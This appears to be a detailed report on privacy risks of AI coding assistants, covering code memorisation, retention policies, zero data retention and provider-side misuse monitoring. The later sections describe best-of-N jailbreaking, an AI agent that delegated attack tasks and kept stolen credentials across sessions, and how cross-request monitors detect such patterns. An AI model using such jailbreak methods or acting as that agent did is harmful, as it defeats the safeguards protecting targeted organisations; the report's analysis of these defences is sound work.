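The studies above used public or synthetic data, and the rates for a private file are probably lower. A private file may occur only once in the training data, while popular public code occurs in hundreds of repositories. The tests also prompted the model with the exact text that came before the passage, which a stranger wouldn't have. Later training reduces memorization too. StarCoder2-15B reproduced 45.5% of a set of passages from its pre-training data before fine-tuning, and 14.5% after one pass through the new Java files.

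But code from coding sessions may well appear in the training data more than once. Forty developers on one codebase will open the same central files repeatedly, and each session may go into the training data separately. If the provider stores individual requests rather than whole conversations, a file that the assistant reads at the start of a long session could appear a hundred times. Good deduplication would remove most of these copies, but a customer can't check how well the provider does it. A former employee, or anyone with an old version of a file, could also supply the preceding text.

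One experiment did use private code. Grigorenko, Stanojević and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter completion model on internal code from JetBrains, their employer. They then tested whether an attacker who can see the model's confidence scores could tell which snippets had been in the training data. The attack scored 0.901 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This shows that an attacker who already has a snippet can recognise it as training data, but not that they could get the model to reproduce a file they have never seen.

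Nobody appears to have documented a case in which code that one customer submitted to an assistant reached another customer through a trained model. The closest reports concern only the collection of data. Zhao and colleagues cite a user's allegation that a coding tool called ZCode uploaded whole Git histories without clear consent, and Cursor staff investigated whether data had reached SpaceX for training.

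This absence is some evidence that coding assistants don't often leak long verbatim passages. They have many users, and researchers look for such leaks, so frequent ones would probably have been found. It is weaker evidence about short passages and keys, because the person who receives one can't tell whose it is, and the owner would notice only by seeing that person's screen.

### Know-how that no text match would reveal

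The lack of reported cases is almost no evidence that models don't leak know-how. If a model has learned a client's pricing rules and writes them into someone else's program in fresh code, the recipient sees only a helpful answer, and the client never sees the code. The provider's checks would also miss the leak if they compare text.

Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, measured how often this happens with public code. They took functions of 10 to 50 lines from the later training data of four open models, in five programming languages, and used another model to keep only those with logic an owner might want to protect. They gave each model a function's signature and the code before it, and let it write the rest. A coding agent then ran the original and the new version on about ten inputs and compared everything they did,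 including return values, errors and files written. A function counted if it met three conditions:

- At least 80% of the results matched.
- The text was clearly different (a score below 0.75 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap).
- An earlier version of the model, from before the training in question, could not write an equivalent.

Between 0.3% and 3.4% of the functions qualified. The largest model, OLMo-3-32B, reproduced 1.0% to 3.4%, depending on the language and dataset. In one example, the original function contained fixed values for particular cities. The model's rewrite had a completely different structure but matched 80% of the original's results, while the earlier version matched none. A text comparison missed 92% of the functions that behaved like the originals.

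The third condition matters because models can write a lot of code without having seen it. The earlier version of OLMo-3-32B already matched the behaviour of up to 6.3% of the functions in C. A client loses little if a model writes a function that any competent programmer would write. The condition is imperfect, though, because the later model had trained on much more than the functions in question and may have improved at programming in general. Meeus and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain some of the apparent leakage.

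For each function that the model reproduced in this way, the training data contained an average of 83 other functions with a similar meaning but different text, compared with 14 for functions it didn't reproduce. This helps the owner of a truly unusual algorithm, which would have few such counterparts. A firm whose developers have written the same house rule into dozens of services is more exposed, since a model could pick up the rule even if each file occurred only once.

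A company could test whether training has exposed its code by planting an invented rule in it, such as a discount that applies only on one odd date, and checking whether later models suggest that rule. Meeus and colleagues list planted functions of this kind as future work. If a model suggested the rule, that would be strong evidence of exposure, but a negative result would show little, because the model might have memorised the rule and need a different prompt to produce it.

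### What providers can do, and what it costs

Secret scanning is the cheapest protection. It works well on keys with a recognisable format but poorly on passwords. In *WildCode Revisited*, nearly half of the flagged conversations held no real secret, but such false alarms matter little because a provider loses little by dropping a harmless conversation. Customers can protect themselves better by replacing any key that has appeared in a session. Training and releasing a model takes time, so they can disable the old key before a model could reveal it.

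**Deduplication** removes repeated copies, the strongest cause of memorisation. In Salerno and colleagues' experiment, going from three copies to one would have cut exact reproduction by the 15B model from 54% to about 8%. Model developers already deduplicate to save computing and improve quality, so this protection takes almost no extra work. It does little about know-how, though. The functions that OLMo-3-32B had learned in substance had on average fewer than one near-copy in the training text. Meeus and colleagues suggest also removing functions that are close in meaning, but leave the right threshold open. This would require comparing the whole collection by meaning, and an aggressive filter would probably remove useful variety too.

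**Differential privacy** is the only one of these methods with a mathematical guarantee. During training, the developer works out how each example would change the model, caps the size of that change and adds random noise before updating the model. For a training procedure *M*, any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one example, and any set *S* of possible results, the guarantee is

P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ *e*^ε × P(*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*) + δ

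ε is the privacy budget, and δ is a small allowance for failure. Leaving δ aside, including a client's file can make any outcome at most about 1.1 times as likely with ε = 0.1, 2.7 times with ε = 1, and about 22,000 times with ε = 10. The guarantee covers know-how as well as text, because *S* can be any behaviour of the model. However, it applies to single examples. If code appears in ten examples, the exponent is roughly ten times as large, so repetition weakens this protection too.

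Catal, Rani and Gall (2025), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation*, fine-tuned six code models on 25 popular Python repositories with and without differential privacy. Even at ε = 10, the models trained with it reproduced about 70% fewer licence texts and almost no import statements. But they reproduced only about 20% less control-flow code, the conditions and loops that carry a program's business logic, so the method was weakest on the code a company would most want to protect.

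Catal and colleagues found no significant loss on HumanEval, a standard set of 164 programming problems, and no significant increase in training time or energy use. But with only six models, their statistical test could detect a difference only if all six changed in the same direction, so it could have missed a modest loss of quality.

JetBrains' experiment suggests that differential privacy makes a model somewhat less useful. It lowered the attack's score from 0.901 to 0.606, not far above guessing. The private model kept 92% of the improvement from ordinary fine-tuning when measured by text overlap with the correct code, but only about 70% when rated by another language model. However, the private model trained on 80,000 examples and the ordinary one on 8 million. Without an ordinary model trained on the same 80,000, we can't tell how much of these differences came from the noise that differential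 privacy adds.

Grigorenko and colleagues used ε ≈ 30, at which the formula allows a factor of about ten trillion. The mathematical guarantee is almost meaningless at that level, so the case for the method rests on the failed attack. They argue that this is enough in practice, and other researchers have also found that loose privacy budgets stop such attacks. But a better attack could still succeed later, which is why people want a guarantee.

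Large models are also harder to train this way, because calculating each example's effect separately takes more computing than ordinary training. As of January 2026, developers had only recently pre-trained the first general language model with a billion parameters using this method, and StarCoder2-15B is fifteen times that size. Both experiments fine-tuned only a small part of a large model, which is easier.

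A provider that discovers a leak after training can try to suppress it with more training. Meeus and colleagues tested this on functions their models had memorised, and every method they tried made the models somewhat worse at writing code. The least damaging method rewarded the model for writing a different but equivalent function. This hides the original text but leaves the know-how in the model.

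## Finding out how long prompts and code are kept, and who can read them

Providers usually keep a copy of a session even if they never train on it. While that copy exists, a thief could steal it, a court could demand it and some of the provider's employees could read it. Standard retention periods range from zero to the life of the account, and most apply to only one of several copies.

### Standard periods

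Anthropic keeps Claude Code sessions for five years, 30 days or not at all, depending on the plan. The table lists these periods with those of the other providers and the date of the information.

| Account | How long the provider keeps prompts and code | As of |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Free, Pro or Max, sharing on | Up to 5 years | July 2026 |
| Claude Free, Pro or Max, sharing off | 30 days | May 2026 |
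| Claude Team, Enterprise or API, standard | 30 days | May 2026 |
| Claude under zero data retention | Nothing after the reply, with exceptions | November 2026 |
| ChatGPT personal plans | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | 2025 |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Qualifying organisations set the period | June 2026 |
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days | Undated |
| Copilot chat on github.com and GitHub Mobile | Life of the account (formerly 28 days) | Autumn 2026 |
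| Copilot in the code editor, Business or Enterprise | Nothing after the reply | 2025 |
| Gemini Code Assist for individuals | Up to 18 months for copies that human reviewers have read | 2025 |
| Gemini Code Assist Standard or Enterprise | Nothing by default | 2025 |
| Gemini API, paid | 55 days | 2025 |
| Cursor, Privacy Mode on | Nothing at the model companies; Cursor may store some code for certain features | 2025–2026 |
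| Cursor, Privacy Mode off | Cursor may store prompts and code; ask for the period | 2026 |

The entries from 2025 are the first to check against the providers' current terms. The OpenAI API figure covers the logs OpenAI uses to look for abuse. It comes second-hand from PhyseaWiki, a reference site that quotes OpenAI's documentation.

According to *How long do you store my data?*, Anthropic's five-year retention period applies to a de-identified copy of chats in its training pipeline. The ordinary copy stays in the user's history until they delete it, and Anthropic then removes it from its back-end systems within 30 days. Excluding deleted chats from future training is not the same as erasing the de-identified copy, so a user who needs that copy erased may need to ask Anthropic directly.

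The cloud provider's retention terms apply to Claude on Amazon Bedrock and to the version of Claude that Google operates. Anthropic's retention policy applies to Claude on Microsoft Foundry and on Anthropic's own platform on AWS.

### Seven days or thirty

Some guides give a shorter period for Anthropic's API. In *Anthropic Claude Data Retention Policy 2026*, a post on the blog of the note-taking app Char, Harshika writes that Anthropic cut API log retention from 30 days to seven on 14 September 2025. Customers could supposedly still arrange 30 days in their data processing agreement. Char lets users connect an Anthropic API key, and the post presents the shorter period as a reason to do so.

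Anthropic's own pages support a 30-day limit for API data. The 7 November 2025 version of *How long do you store my organization's data?*, published almost two months after the supposed cut to seven days, states that Anthropic deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days. The June 2026 version gives the same figure. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* doesn't mention seven days either, but it covers consumer accounts, so the omission is weak evidence about the API.

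As of 25 November 2026, Anthropic's newer *API and data retention* describes conversation content as "not retained by default", except on the most capable models, which require 30-day retention. Yet it refers readers to the commercial policy for the standard periods, and the Claude Console labels the ordinary setting "Standard data retention (30-day retention)". Most likely, "not retained" refers to what the API's features store in order to work, while 30 days is the limit for everything Anthropic logs in the background.

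"Within 30 days" is a maximum. Anthropic could delete a request after seven days without breaking its policy, but a customer couldn't require it to. A company filling in a client's security questionnaire should therefore write 30 days. If the client insists on less, the company needs a zero data retention agreement.

### Sessions that stay until someone deletes them

The 30-day retention period for Team and Enterprise seats fits terminal sessions, because the developer's machine stores the history needed to resume them. In products that let people save and continue their work, Anthropic keeps chats and coding sessions until the customer deletes them, then takes up to 30 more days to remove them from its back-end systems. Claude Code's cloud sessions appear to fall into this group. Users can delete them one at a time, but a task run from a phone in March may still be stored in December if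 nobody has deleted it.

Companies often want old sessions deleted automatically, without relying on each developer. Anthropic does not train on Team plan data by default, but it offers custom retention controls only on the Enterprise plan. An Enterprise owner can set a retention period of 30 days or longer. Until an owner sets one, Enterprise data is kept indefinitely, according to Anthropic's *Configure custom data retention controls for Enterprise plans*.

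The retention period runs from the last activity in a chat, and opening the chat restarts it. A chat with a 30-day limit whose last message came on 1 March expires after 31 March, unless a colleague opens it before then. Chats inside a project (a shared folder of conversations and reference files) follow the project's period instead, and projects have no limit by default. If the owner sets a 30-day limit for chats but none for projects, a debugging conversation saved in a project never expires.

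A shorter retention period takes effect as soon as the owner saves it. A daily process then permanently deletes everything outside the new limit, so the owner has to copy any conversations they want to keep before saving the change.

The controls also don't apply to features that run Claude Code in the cloud, whose sessions hold the most code. The exception is cloud sessions that Claude started from a chat, which are deleted when the chat is. A company has to delete other cloud sessions by hand or restrict who can start them.

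The lack of a retention control on Team matters less for a small firm that uses Claude Code only in the terminal, because the standard 30 days already apply to those sessions. It matters more for firms that also discuss unreleased products in Claude chat. Moving 40 developers from Team to Enterprise could cost thousands of dollars a month. A monthly reminder to delete old chats would partly serve the same purpose, though nobody could enforce it.

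### Six years of transcripts for the compliance team

Enterprise also has a feature that lengthens retention, the Compliance API, which lets a company's security staff retrieve what employees have done with Claude. Since August 2026 it has also covered Claude Code in the terminal and the desktop app. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* describes a transcript, hosted on Anthropic's servers, that combines each session's prompts, responses and tool activity and links them to the user's verified email address.

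Anthropic stores these transcripts for six years by default, or for the organisation's custom conversation period if it has set one. A company that already used the Compliance API for chats could query coding sessions with its existing key and no new integration. Its compliance officer may not have known that Anthropic was now keeping its developers' sessions for that long.

A bank that must show regulators who changed a payment system may want to keep all six years. A software firm that chose Enterprise for tighter control of its code probably wants 30 days, and should set that as the custom period before it enables the API. The API doesn't collect local sessions from organisations with zero data retention, and it keeps them for 30 days for organisations set up for health data.

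The beta coverage left out Claude Code on the web, sessions using an API key and sessions through other cloud platforms, so an auditor relying on it alone would have missed developers who work that way.

### Features that have to store something

A request that goes to the model and comes straight back doesn't need storage, but some API features do. The following periods are Anthropic's as of November 2026:

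- Batch processing, which runs large jobs later at the provider's convenience, keeps data for 29 days.
- Code execution, in which Claude runs programs on Anthropic's servers, keeps the container's data for up to 30 days.
- Files uploaded through the Files API stay until the customer deletes them or they reach an expiry date the customer has set.
- Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted agent service, keeps transcripts until the customer deletes them, except where the customer hosts the agents itself.

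Claude Code's ordinary work in a terminal doesn't depend on any of these, but they matter to a team that builds its own tools. Suppose an engineer writes a nightly script that uploads an archive of the repository and has Claude review it. If nobody deleted the uploads, the company's API account would hold 365 copies of the repository after a year, even though its privacy officer had recorded the API's retention as 30 days. Adding one line at the end of the script to delete the upload, or setting an expiry date on each upload, would prevent this.

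### Feedback and flagged sessions

Anthropic now keeps `/feedback` transcripts for five years. In August 2025 it kept them for only 30 days, saying they could be sensitive. A team that wrote its bug-reporting rules at that time has good reason to revise them.

Anthropic also makes an exception for sessions that its safety classifiers flag as breaking the usage policy. It may keep the inputs and outputs for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. This applies to personal and commercial accounts, even those with zero data retention. A classifier can be wrong, so Anthropic might keep a harmless session about a security tool for up to two years.

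### Copilot chats now last as long as the account

GitHub used to delete Copilot chats on its website and in its mobile app after 28 days. In August 2026 Smith reported that GitHub would merge both chat services with Copilot's cloud agent, starting no earlier than 28 September, and would then keep chat data for the lifetime of the account. The cloud agent already kept its data indefinitely, according to Hyrax's *Two GitHub Copilot Defaults Your Legal Team Hasn't Seen* (2026).

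An organisation can decline the merged chat, but according to Hyrax it then loses Copilot on github.com and GitHub Mobile. No setting lets it keep both the chat and the 28-day retention period. Hyrax sells a code review product that keeps its own audit trail, so it benefits from making GitHub's defaults look bad, but it agrees with Smith on the length of the period.

GitHub has since described Copilot as "now one connected experience in the cloud", and developers can also start cloud tasks from VS Code or the command line. A developer who considers the editor private may therefore create a lasting record by sending a question from it to the cloud. A company that approved Copilot because of the 28-day retention period has to review that approval and can't assume that the editor and the website still follow the same rule.

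How long prompts and code are kept can also depend on the model. Since 26 August, administrators of Copilot Business and Enterprise have had a setting that makes new models available by default. It leaves out models that GitHub's data retention agreement doesn't cover, such as Fable 5, according to GitHub's *Default model enablement for Copilot Business and Enterprise* (2026). Before switching on one of these models, an administrator should find out how long its maker keeps the requests.

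### The copy on the developer's own machine

Claude Code saves a transcript of every session to `~/.claude/projects/` on the user's computer, whatever the contract. The transcript is unencrypted and includes file contents, command output and pasted text. Anthropic warns that if the assistant reads a password from a `.env` file or a command prints one, the transcript will contain it in plain text, protected only by the operating system's file permissions. Codex also stores session logs locally, under `~/.codex/sessions`.

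Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days by default. Willison (2025) called this a "nasty default" and recommended setting `cleanupPeriodDays` to 99999, which delays deletion for 274 years. He reported having 379 MB of logs, which he turns into readable records of his projects. On a laptop that holds client code, the same setting would build up a searchable archive of everything the assistant had read.

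The default also has exceptions. Recent versions of Claude Code keep transcripts indefinitely if the developer started or last continued the session in the Claude Desktop app, unless the developer sets `desktopSessionCleanupPeriodDays`. Claude Code also doesn't delete its memory files, which contain its notes about a project. If a settings file contains errors, Claude Code may pause deletion altogether, and the `/status` command then shows a warning.

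A company can set `cleanupPeriodDays` in the managed settings that it installs on every machine, which also limits the age of Desktop transcripts. The shortest period is one day. Setting the environment variable `CLAUDE_CODE_SKIP_PROMPT_HISTORY` stops Claude Code from writing transcripts, but sessions then can't be resumed. Permission rules that forbid the assistant from reading credential files help more than either setting, because they also keep passwords from reaching the provider.

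When a contract ends, the developer can run `claude purge` in the client's project folder to delete its transcripts, memory and prompt history. The command doesn't remove memory dumps made with `/heapdump`, which contain the full conversation and any credentials the program held at the time. It also doesn't delete backups, so if the laptop copies its home folder to a backup service every night, the transcripts remain there for as long as that service keeps them.

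### The order in *The New York Times* v. OpenAI

Every provider reserves the right to keep data when the law requires it, and in 2025 a court used that exception on a very large scale.

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training models on its articles. The newspaper and other publishers suspected that some people used ChatGPT to get around paywalls and then deleted the chats, destroying the evidence. On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge at the federal court in Manhattan, ordered OpenAI to preserve, until further notice, all output log data that it would otherwise delete.

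OpenAI normally erased deleted chats, temporary chats and API data within 30 days, but the order required it to keep them. The order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team (now called Business), as well as API requests made without zero data retention. It didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu.

The court's order affected some customers on commercial terms as well as consumers. A developer who ran a coding tool on an ordinary OpenAI API key had commercial terms with a 30-day retention limit, which the court suspended. A company with zero data retention had no stored data to preserve.

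OpenAI objected that the demand was far too broad and broke its privacy promises to users, but District Judge Sidney Stein left the order in place in June. OpenAI moved the data to a separate system that it said only a small, audited legal and security team could open. On 9 October 2025, the court approved the parties' agreement to end the arrangement. OpenAI's duty to keep new data had ended on 26 September. The publishers kept their claim to the data already saved from April to September, and OpenAI had to keep preserving chats from accounts the publishers had flagged.

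On 7 November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers' side a different set of logs, 20 million ChatGPT conversations sampled at random from December 2022 to November 2024, after removing identifying details. OpenAI objected that almost none of them were relevant to the case. Wang refused to reconsider in December, and Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. Stein found the users' privacy interest weaker than that of people whose phones the authorities had tapped, because the users had voluntarily shared their conversations with OpenAI.

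The sample covered personal accounts, not business plans or the API. A protective order limits who may see the logs and what they may use them for, but, as with Anthropic's training data, removing identifying details leaves any pasted code intact. OpenAI had these conversations because it keeps saved chats indefinitely and the users had never deleted them, not because the court had stopped their deletion.

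### What a longer period adds

If use is steady, the amount of data a provider holds is the daily volume multiplied by the retention period. A developer who runs one session every working day has about 21 sessions stored under a 30-day rule and about 1,250 under a five-year rule, so a breach could expose roughly sixty times as much under the longer rule.

Breaches of AI providers happen. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a database of the Chinese AI lab DeepSeek open to the internet without a password. It held more than a million lines of logs, including chat histories and secret keys. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz reported it, but Wiz couldn't know whether someone else had found it first.

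How valuable old data is to a thief depends on what it contains. A company that replaces its keys every 90 days loses little if someone steals a key from three years ago. But an unusual algorithm or a conversation about an unfixed security flaw may be just as valuable years later.

Encryption only partly limits who can read stored prompts and code. Anthropic encrypts its disks, which protects the data if someone steals a disk but not if someone gets in through the systems that read it. Customers of Bedrock and Google's platform can manage their own keys, and OpenAI offers business customers a similar option. If a customer withdraws the key, the stored data becomes unreadable, which is useful if the relationship with the provider ends badly.

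Older records tend to be more useful to the other side in a lawsuit, because disputes about who copied what can cover years of work. The other side can demand a company's own transcripts as well as the provider's. Suppose someone changes jobs, the new firm is accused of copying the old one's software, and its developers' prompts include "make it work like the old system". A 30-day deletion rule would usually have removed that prompt before anyone sued. But once a company expects a lawsuit, it generally has to stop deleting relevant records, so it can't shorten the retention period then. Saved transcripts could also clear the firm by showing that its developers wrote the feature from scratch.

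More people can read a stored session than most developers assume. According to Anthropic's privacy pages, its staff can't open conversations by default, but they may do so when a user sends feedback or when they investigate misuse. Anthropic lets only approved reviewers see the data it keeps from use of its most capable models, and it records each access in a log that they can't alter. Google's reviewers may read sessions from individual Code Assist accounts. On a Claude Enterprise plan with the Compliance API, the employer's security team can also read sessions, including anything personal that a developer pastes into Claude Code on a work account. Anyone who can open the developer's home folder can read the sessions stored there without going through the provider.

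## Zero data retention and the exception for the most capable models

Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider normally keeps no copy of a session that could be stolen or demanded by a court. Companies have to apply for ZDR, and it never covers all their use of an assistant. Since June 2026, Anthropic has also excluded its most capable models from ZDR, except for customers that meet further conditions.

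### Applying for it

To get ZDR from Anthropic, a company asks the sales team or its account manager. Anthropic checks whether the company is eligible and then enables ZDR for one organisation, the unit that groups a customer's users, keys and bills. A company that later opens a second organisation, perhaps for a subsidiary, has to apply again. Anthropic calls eligible customers "qualified accounts" but doesn't list the criteria, so a small company has to ask whether it qualifies.

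Claude Code can run under ZDR either with API keys from a commercial organisation that has ZDR or through a separate arrangement for Claude Code on the Enterprise plan. Administrators can't turn on the Enterprise arrangement themselves. The Team plan has no ZDR option, so a Team customer that needs it has to move its developers to API keys or to Enterprise.

According to Anthropic, even an approved company's ZDR excludes chat on the Enterprise plan, Claude for Excel and the Console's playground, where developers try out prompts. Anthropic may therefore store a function that a developer pastes into the playground, although it would not store the same function sent from Claude Code.

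OpenAI also requires approval for ZDR. As of 23 November, OpenAI said an approved customer could apply ZDR to its whole organisation or to single projects, and could exempt a project. The alternative, Modified Abuse Monitoring, keeps prompts out of the logs that OpenAI checks for misuse but lets the API's features store data. With either option, the customer becomes responsible for making sure its users follow OpenAI's policies.

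### What ZDR blocks and what it leaves stored

For Enterprise customers with zero data retention (ZDR), Anthropic's servers block the Claude Code features that need stored prompts, including cloud sessions. Anthropic warns API customers not to rely on such a block. Most features that ZDR doesn't cover still work on the API, and Anthropic keeps their data for each feature's own retention period. A nightly script that uploads the repository through the API would therefore still leave stored copies.

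Since February 2026, Anthropic's web search and fetch tools have by default run code on its servers to filter results. Code execution isn't eligible for ZDR, so a team that builds its own assistant has to set `allowed_callers` to `["direct"]` to bring its searches back under the agreement.

Prompt caching still works at both companies. OpenAI may keep encrypted intermediate results for up to 24 hours on the machines that run the model. Its background mode, meant for slow replies, also writes the response to disk for about ten minutes. A client that reads "zero" literally could object to either practice, so a company should mention them before it promises in writing that its suppliers store nothing.

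Providers keep some records even under ZDR. Anthropic says it stores the results of its safety classifiers to enforce its usage policy, in addition to flagged sessions and data that the law requires it to keep. It may also keep a company's usage statistics if the company has metrics logging on in Claude Code. OpenAI keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material, because US law obliges it to report them.

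### The rule of 9 June 2026

When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, it designated both "covered models". Anthropic's *Covered Models* defines these as models that are a substantial step up in capability and create elevated risk if misused. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards, especially for cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic began keeping all prompts and outputs from both models for 30 days, on every platform that offered them. It has since added versions 5.1 (31 August) and 5.2 (9 November) to the list.

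Most customers noticed no change, because Anthropic already stored their sessions for at least that long. The rule affected companies with ZDR, which had to accept storage or do without the new models. Customers of Amazon Bedrock and Google's platform also had to enable retention, but their data stays with the cloud company. On Microsoft Foundry, the setting applies to a whole Azure subscription, so a ZDR customer needs a second subscription to use Fable.

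A company can give up ZDR in one Claude Console workspace (a subdivision of the organisation with its own API keys) and keep it elsewhere. According to Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace*, an administrator picks the workspace, selects 30-day retention and accepts additional terms. The change usually takes effect at once and applies only to new requests. This option isn't available for the default workspace, which follows the organisation's setting. An administrator can turn retention off again unless the workspace uses the company's own encryption keys, so it is best to decide about those keys before turning retention on.

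Anthropic's reason for the rule is that some attacks are visible only across many requests. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one gets through. If one variation in 200 succeeds, an attacker who sends 600 has a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.995⁶⁰⁰). A filter that checks each request separately would have to catch all 600, whereas a system that can see the near-identical prompts from one account together can stop the attack early.

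Espionage and extortion campaigns are harder to detect from single requests, because each step can be ordinary technical work. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites an operation against about 50 organisations that Anthropic described in September. In that case, an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

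Anthropic said it didn't want the data for training. When it introduced the rule, it limited human review to conversations flagged for potential serious harm, or cases where the customer asked for it in writing. In *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, Anthropic also promised that reviewers would use tools that prevent exporting, copying or downloading. By December, the policy gave flagged content only as an example of when people may review conversations, and no longer mentioned the tools. Anthropic may have changed only the wording, but a company that approved Fable based on the June text has good reason to ask whether the practices changed too.

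### How companies reacted

Companies in regulated industries had the most trouble with the rule. Banks, law firms and drug companies must control who sees certain material, and a company that adds a supplier that stores data may have to notify its own customers and rewrite contracts. Anthropic acknowledged that many enterprises it spoke to found models with data retention difficult to use, though they generally understood the security argument. One customer told Anthropic that its later change would let the firm use AI in parts of the business where it previously couldn't.

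Software companies that build on Claude had a related problem because they had promised confidentiality to their own customers. GitHub, for example, excluded Fable 5 from the models it enables by default for Copilot's business customers.

*How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, a June response from the analyst firm Forrester, raised another concern, that safety monitoring could also make a company's data visible to governments. Nothing suggests that Anthropic introduced the rule for this purpose. But a ZDR customer that turned retention on gave courts and government agencies more data to demand, because Anthropic had previously stored that customer's prompts and outputs only in limited cases, such as flagged sessions.

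### Two ways to monitor without the provider's copy

On 19 August, OpenAI previewed a different approach in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that some serious risks appear only across several interactions. Its Private Safety Processing would let automated systems examine those interactions without giving OpenAI's staff access to them. Axios contrasted the preview with Anthropic's rule in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

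Reuters reported a day later that Anthropic planned to let enterprise customers keep the required data in their own cloud. Anthropic confirmed this on 1 September in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. It had designed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) with more than 100 customers, including the security chiefs of the largest US banks. Wells Fargo's chief information security officer said his bank had helped to shape EFS because the industry needed such safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

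| | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Where the data sits | Storage the customer controls; a second version uses OpenAI's servers | The customer's own cloud account |
| Who holds the keys | The customer | The customer, if it chooses that option |
| What the automated system reads | Prompts and responses from related interactions | A rolling window of the customer's traffic |
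| What leaves the system | A category and severity for OpenAI; a full alert for the customer | A report for the customer without prompts or responses |
| Who reviews an alert | The customer, while OpenAI decides on enforcement | The customer's staff |
| Who pays | OpenAI's announcement gives no price; the customer supplies its own storage | Anthropic charges nothing; the customer pays its cloud company for storage and data transfer |

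Someone who steals a payments company's API key could use it for a week to study the company's login system, write a script that tests passwords, and sort the results. Any one of those requests could have come from an ordinary developer.

OpenAI's system keeps the requests and replies in storage that the company controls. OpenAI's software examines them together and detects the pattern. OpenAI learns the type and severity of the activity, and can use this to decide whether to act against the account. The company receives the full alert, looks up the sessions in its own storage and cancels the key. If the week's work were actually an authorised security test, the company could share some of the content to appeal.

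Anthropic's system sends the data to the customer's cloud account, where Anthropic's software looks for signs of problems such as cyberattacks, biological weapons work or stolen credentials. When it finds a pattern, it creates what Anthropic calls a Safety Case. The customer's security team can download this report or load it into the software it already uses to collect security alerts, and then read the original sessions itself. Anthropic's announcement mentions flags that go to the customer but none that go to Anthropic's staff.

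Both systems would help in this example, because the customer wants to catch the thief. They differ more if the customer is misusing the model. OpenAI's signal gives OpenAI grounds to act without the customer's cooperation. An alert that goes only to the customer then does little, although Anthropic still checks each request as it arrives. This may be one reason for Anthropic to decide which organisations qualify.

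Storage should cost little. If the system stored every request in full, the 100-request session from the earlier cost estimate would take up about 56 MB, at four characters per token. Forty developers each running one such session per working day would accumulate about 47 GB in a month, which costs a dollar or two to store at ordinary cloud prices. Setting up the keys and access rules, and keeping someone available to answer alerts, would cost far more.

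### Where both systems stand in December 2026

OpenAI began rolling out Private Safety Processing on 22 September, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a blog post by the consultancy Convective. By 23 November, OpenAI's documentation listed it as a form of zero data retention, with a setup guide and a technical white paper. Customers must provide their own storage to use it.

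The same documentation weakens OpenAI's claim to have avoided Anthropic's rule. After written notice, OpenAI can make a model ineligible for ZDR for particular customers in one of two ways. Under the first, it keeps their content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure, and people can't read it unless the law requires it. Under the second, which it can use to investigate or prevent severe risks, it may store content that its classifiers flag, and people may read it. OpenAI can therefore impose retention too, but on selected customers instead of everyone who uses a model.

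*Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on 23 November that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. A day later, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) described the release as a public beta. The feature is available on Anthropic's platform, its platform on AWS, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, with support for Microsoft Foundry still to come. On Bedrock and the Google-run version of Claude, the cloud company operates the safeguards and the data stays in its environment.

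Only eligible organisations can join the public beta, and Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* says that filling in the request form doesn't guarantee access.

Under EFS, Anthropic's batch service doesn't accept new jobs, and its hosted agent service doesn't run sessions. If a company uses its own encryption key, covered models also can't produce structured outputs (replies in a fixed format that other software can read). Developers who use Claude Code in a terminal may never notice these limits, but a team with its own tools should test those tools before switching.

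Some eligible customers don't need EFS yet. Since September, Anthropic has let them use Fable under ordinary ZDR as a temporary measure, and in November the option also covered Fable 5.2. Anthropic or the cloud provider contacts these companies, though others can apply. The option is only for a company's internal business applications. That probably includes work on its own source code but not a product that it sells. Anthropic hasn't announced an end date and may change or withdraw the option at any time, so a company that relies on it should prepare for EFS now.

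### Whether a copy in your own cloud is zero retention

CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* quotes Anthropic as saying that EFS gives customers "complete privacy (the same as a zero data retention policy)". This is accurate under Anthropic's definition of zero data retention, which has always meant that Anthropic doesn't store the data. Neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud company's can read the conversations, and Anthropic doesn't use them to train models or classifiers. Anthropic doesn't promise personal accounts that it won't train on their flagged conversations.

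*Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (Popular AI, 2026) had already objected to this way of counting, arguing that where a mandatory copy is kept is a separate question from whether one exists. The Stack made a similar point in September, noting that customers still have to store data for Anthropic's systems to monitor.

The objection is right about the customer's own risks. Under ordinary ZDR, a company can delete its developers' transcripts after a day and have almost nothing left, but EFS requires it to keep a central archive of everything its assistants read on the covered models, including any passwords they printed. Someone who breaks into the company's cloud account could take the archive, and an opponent in a lawsuit could demand it from the company directly.

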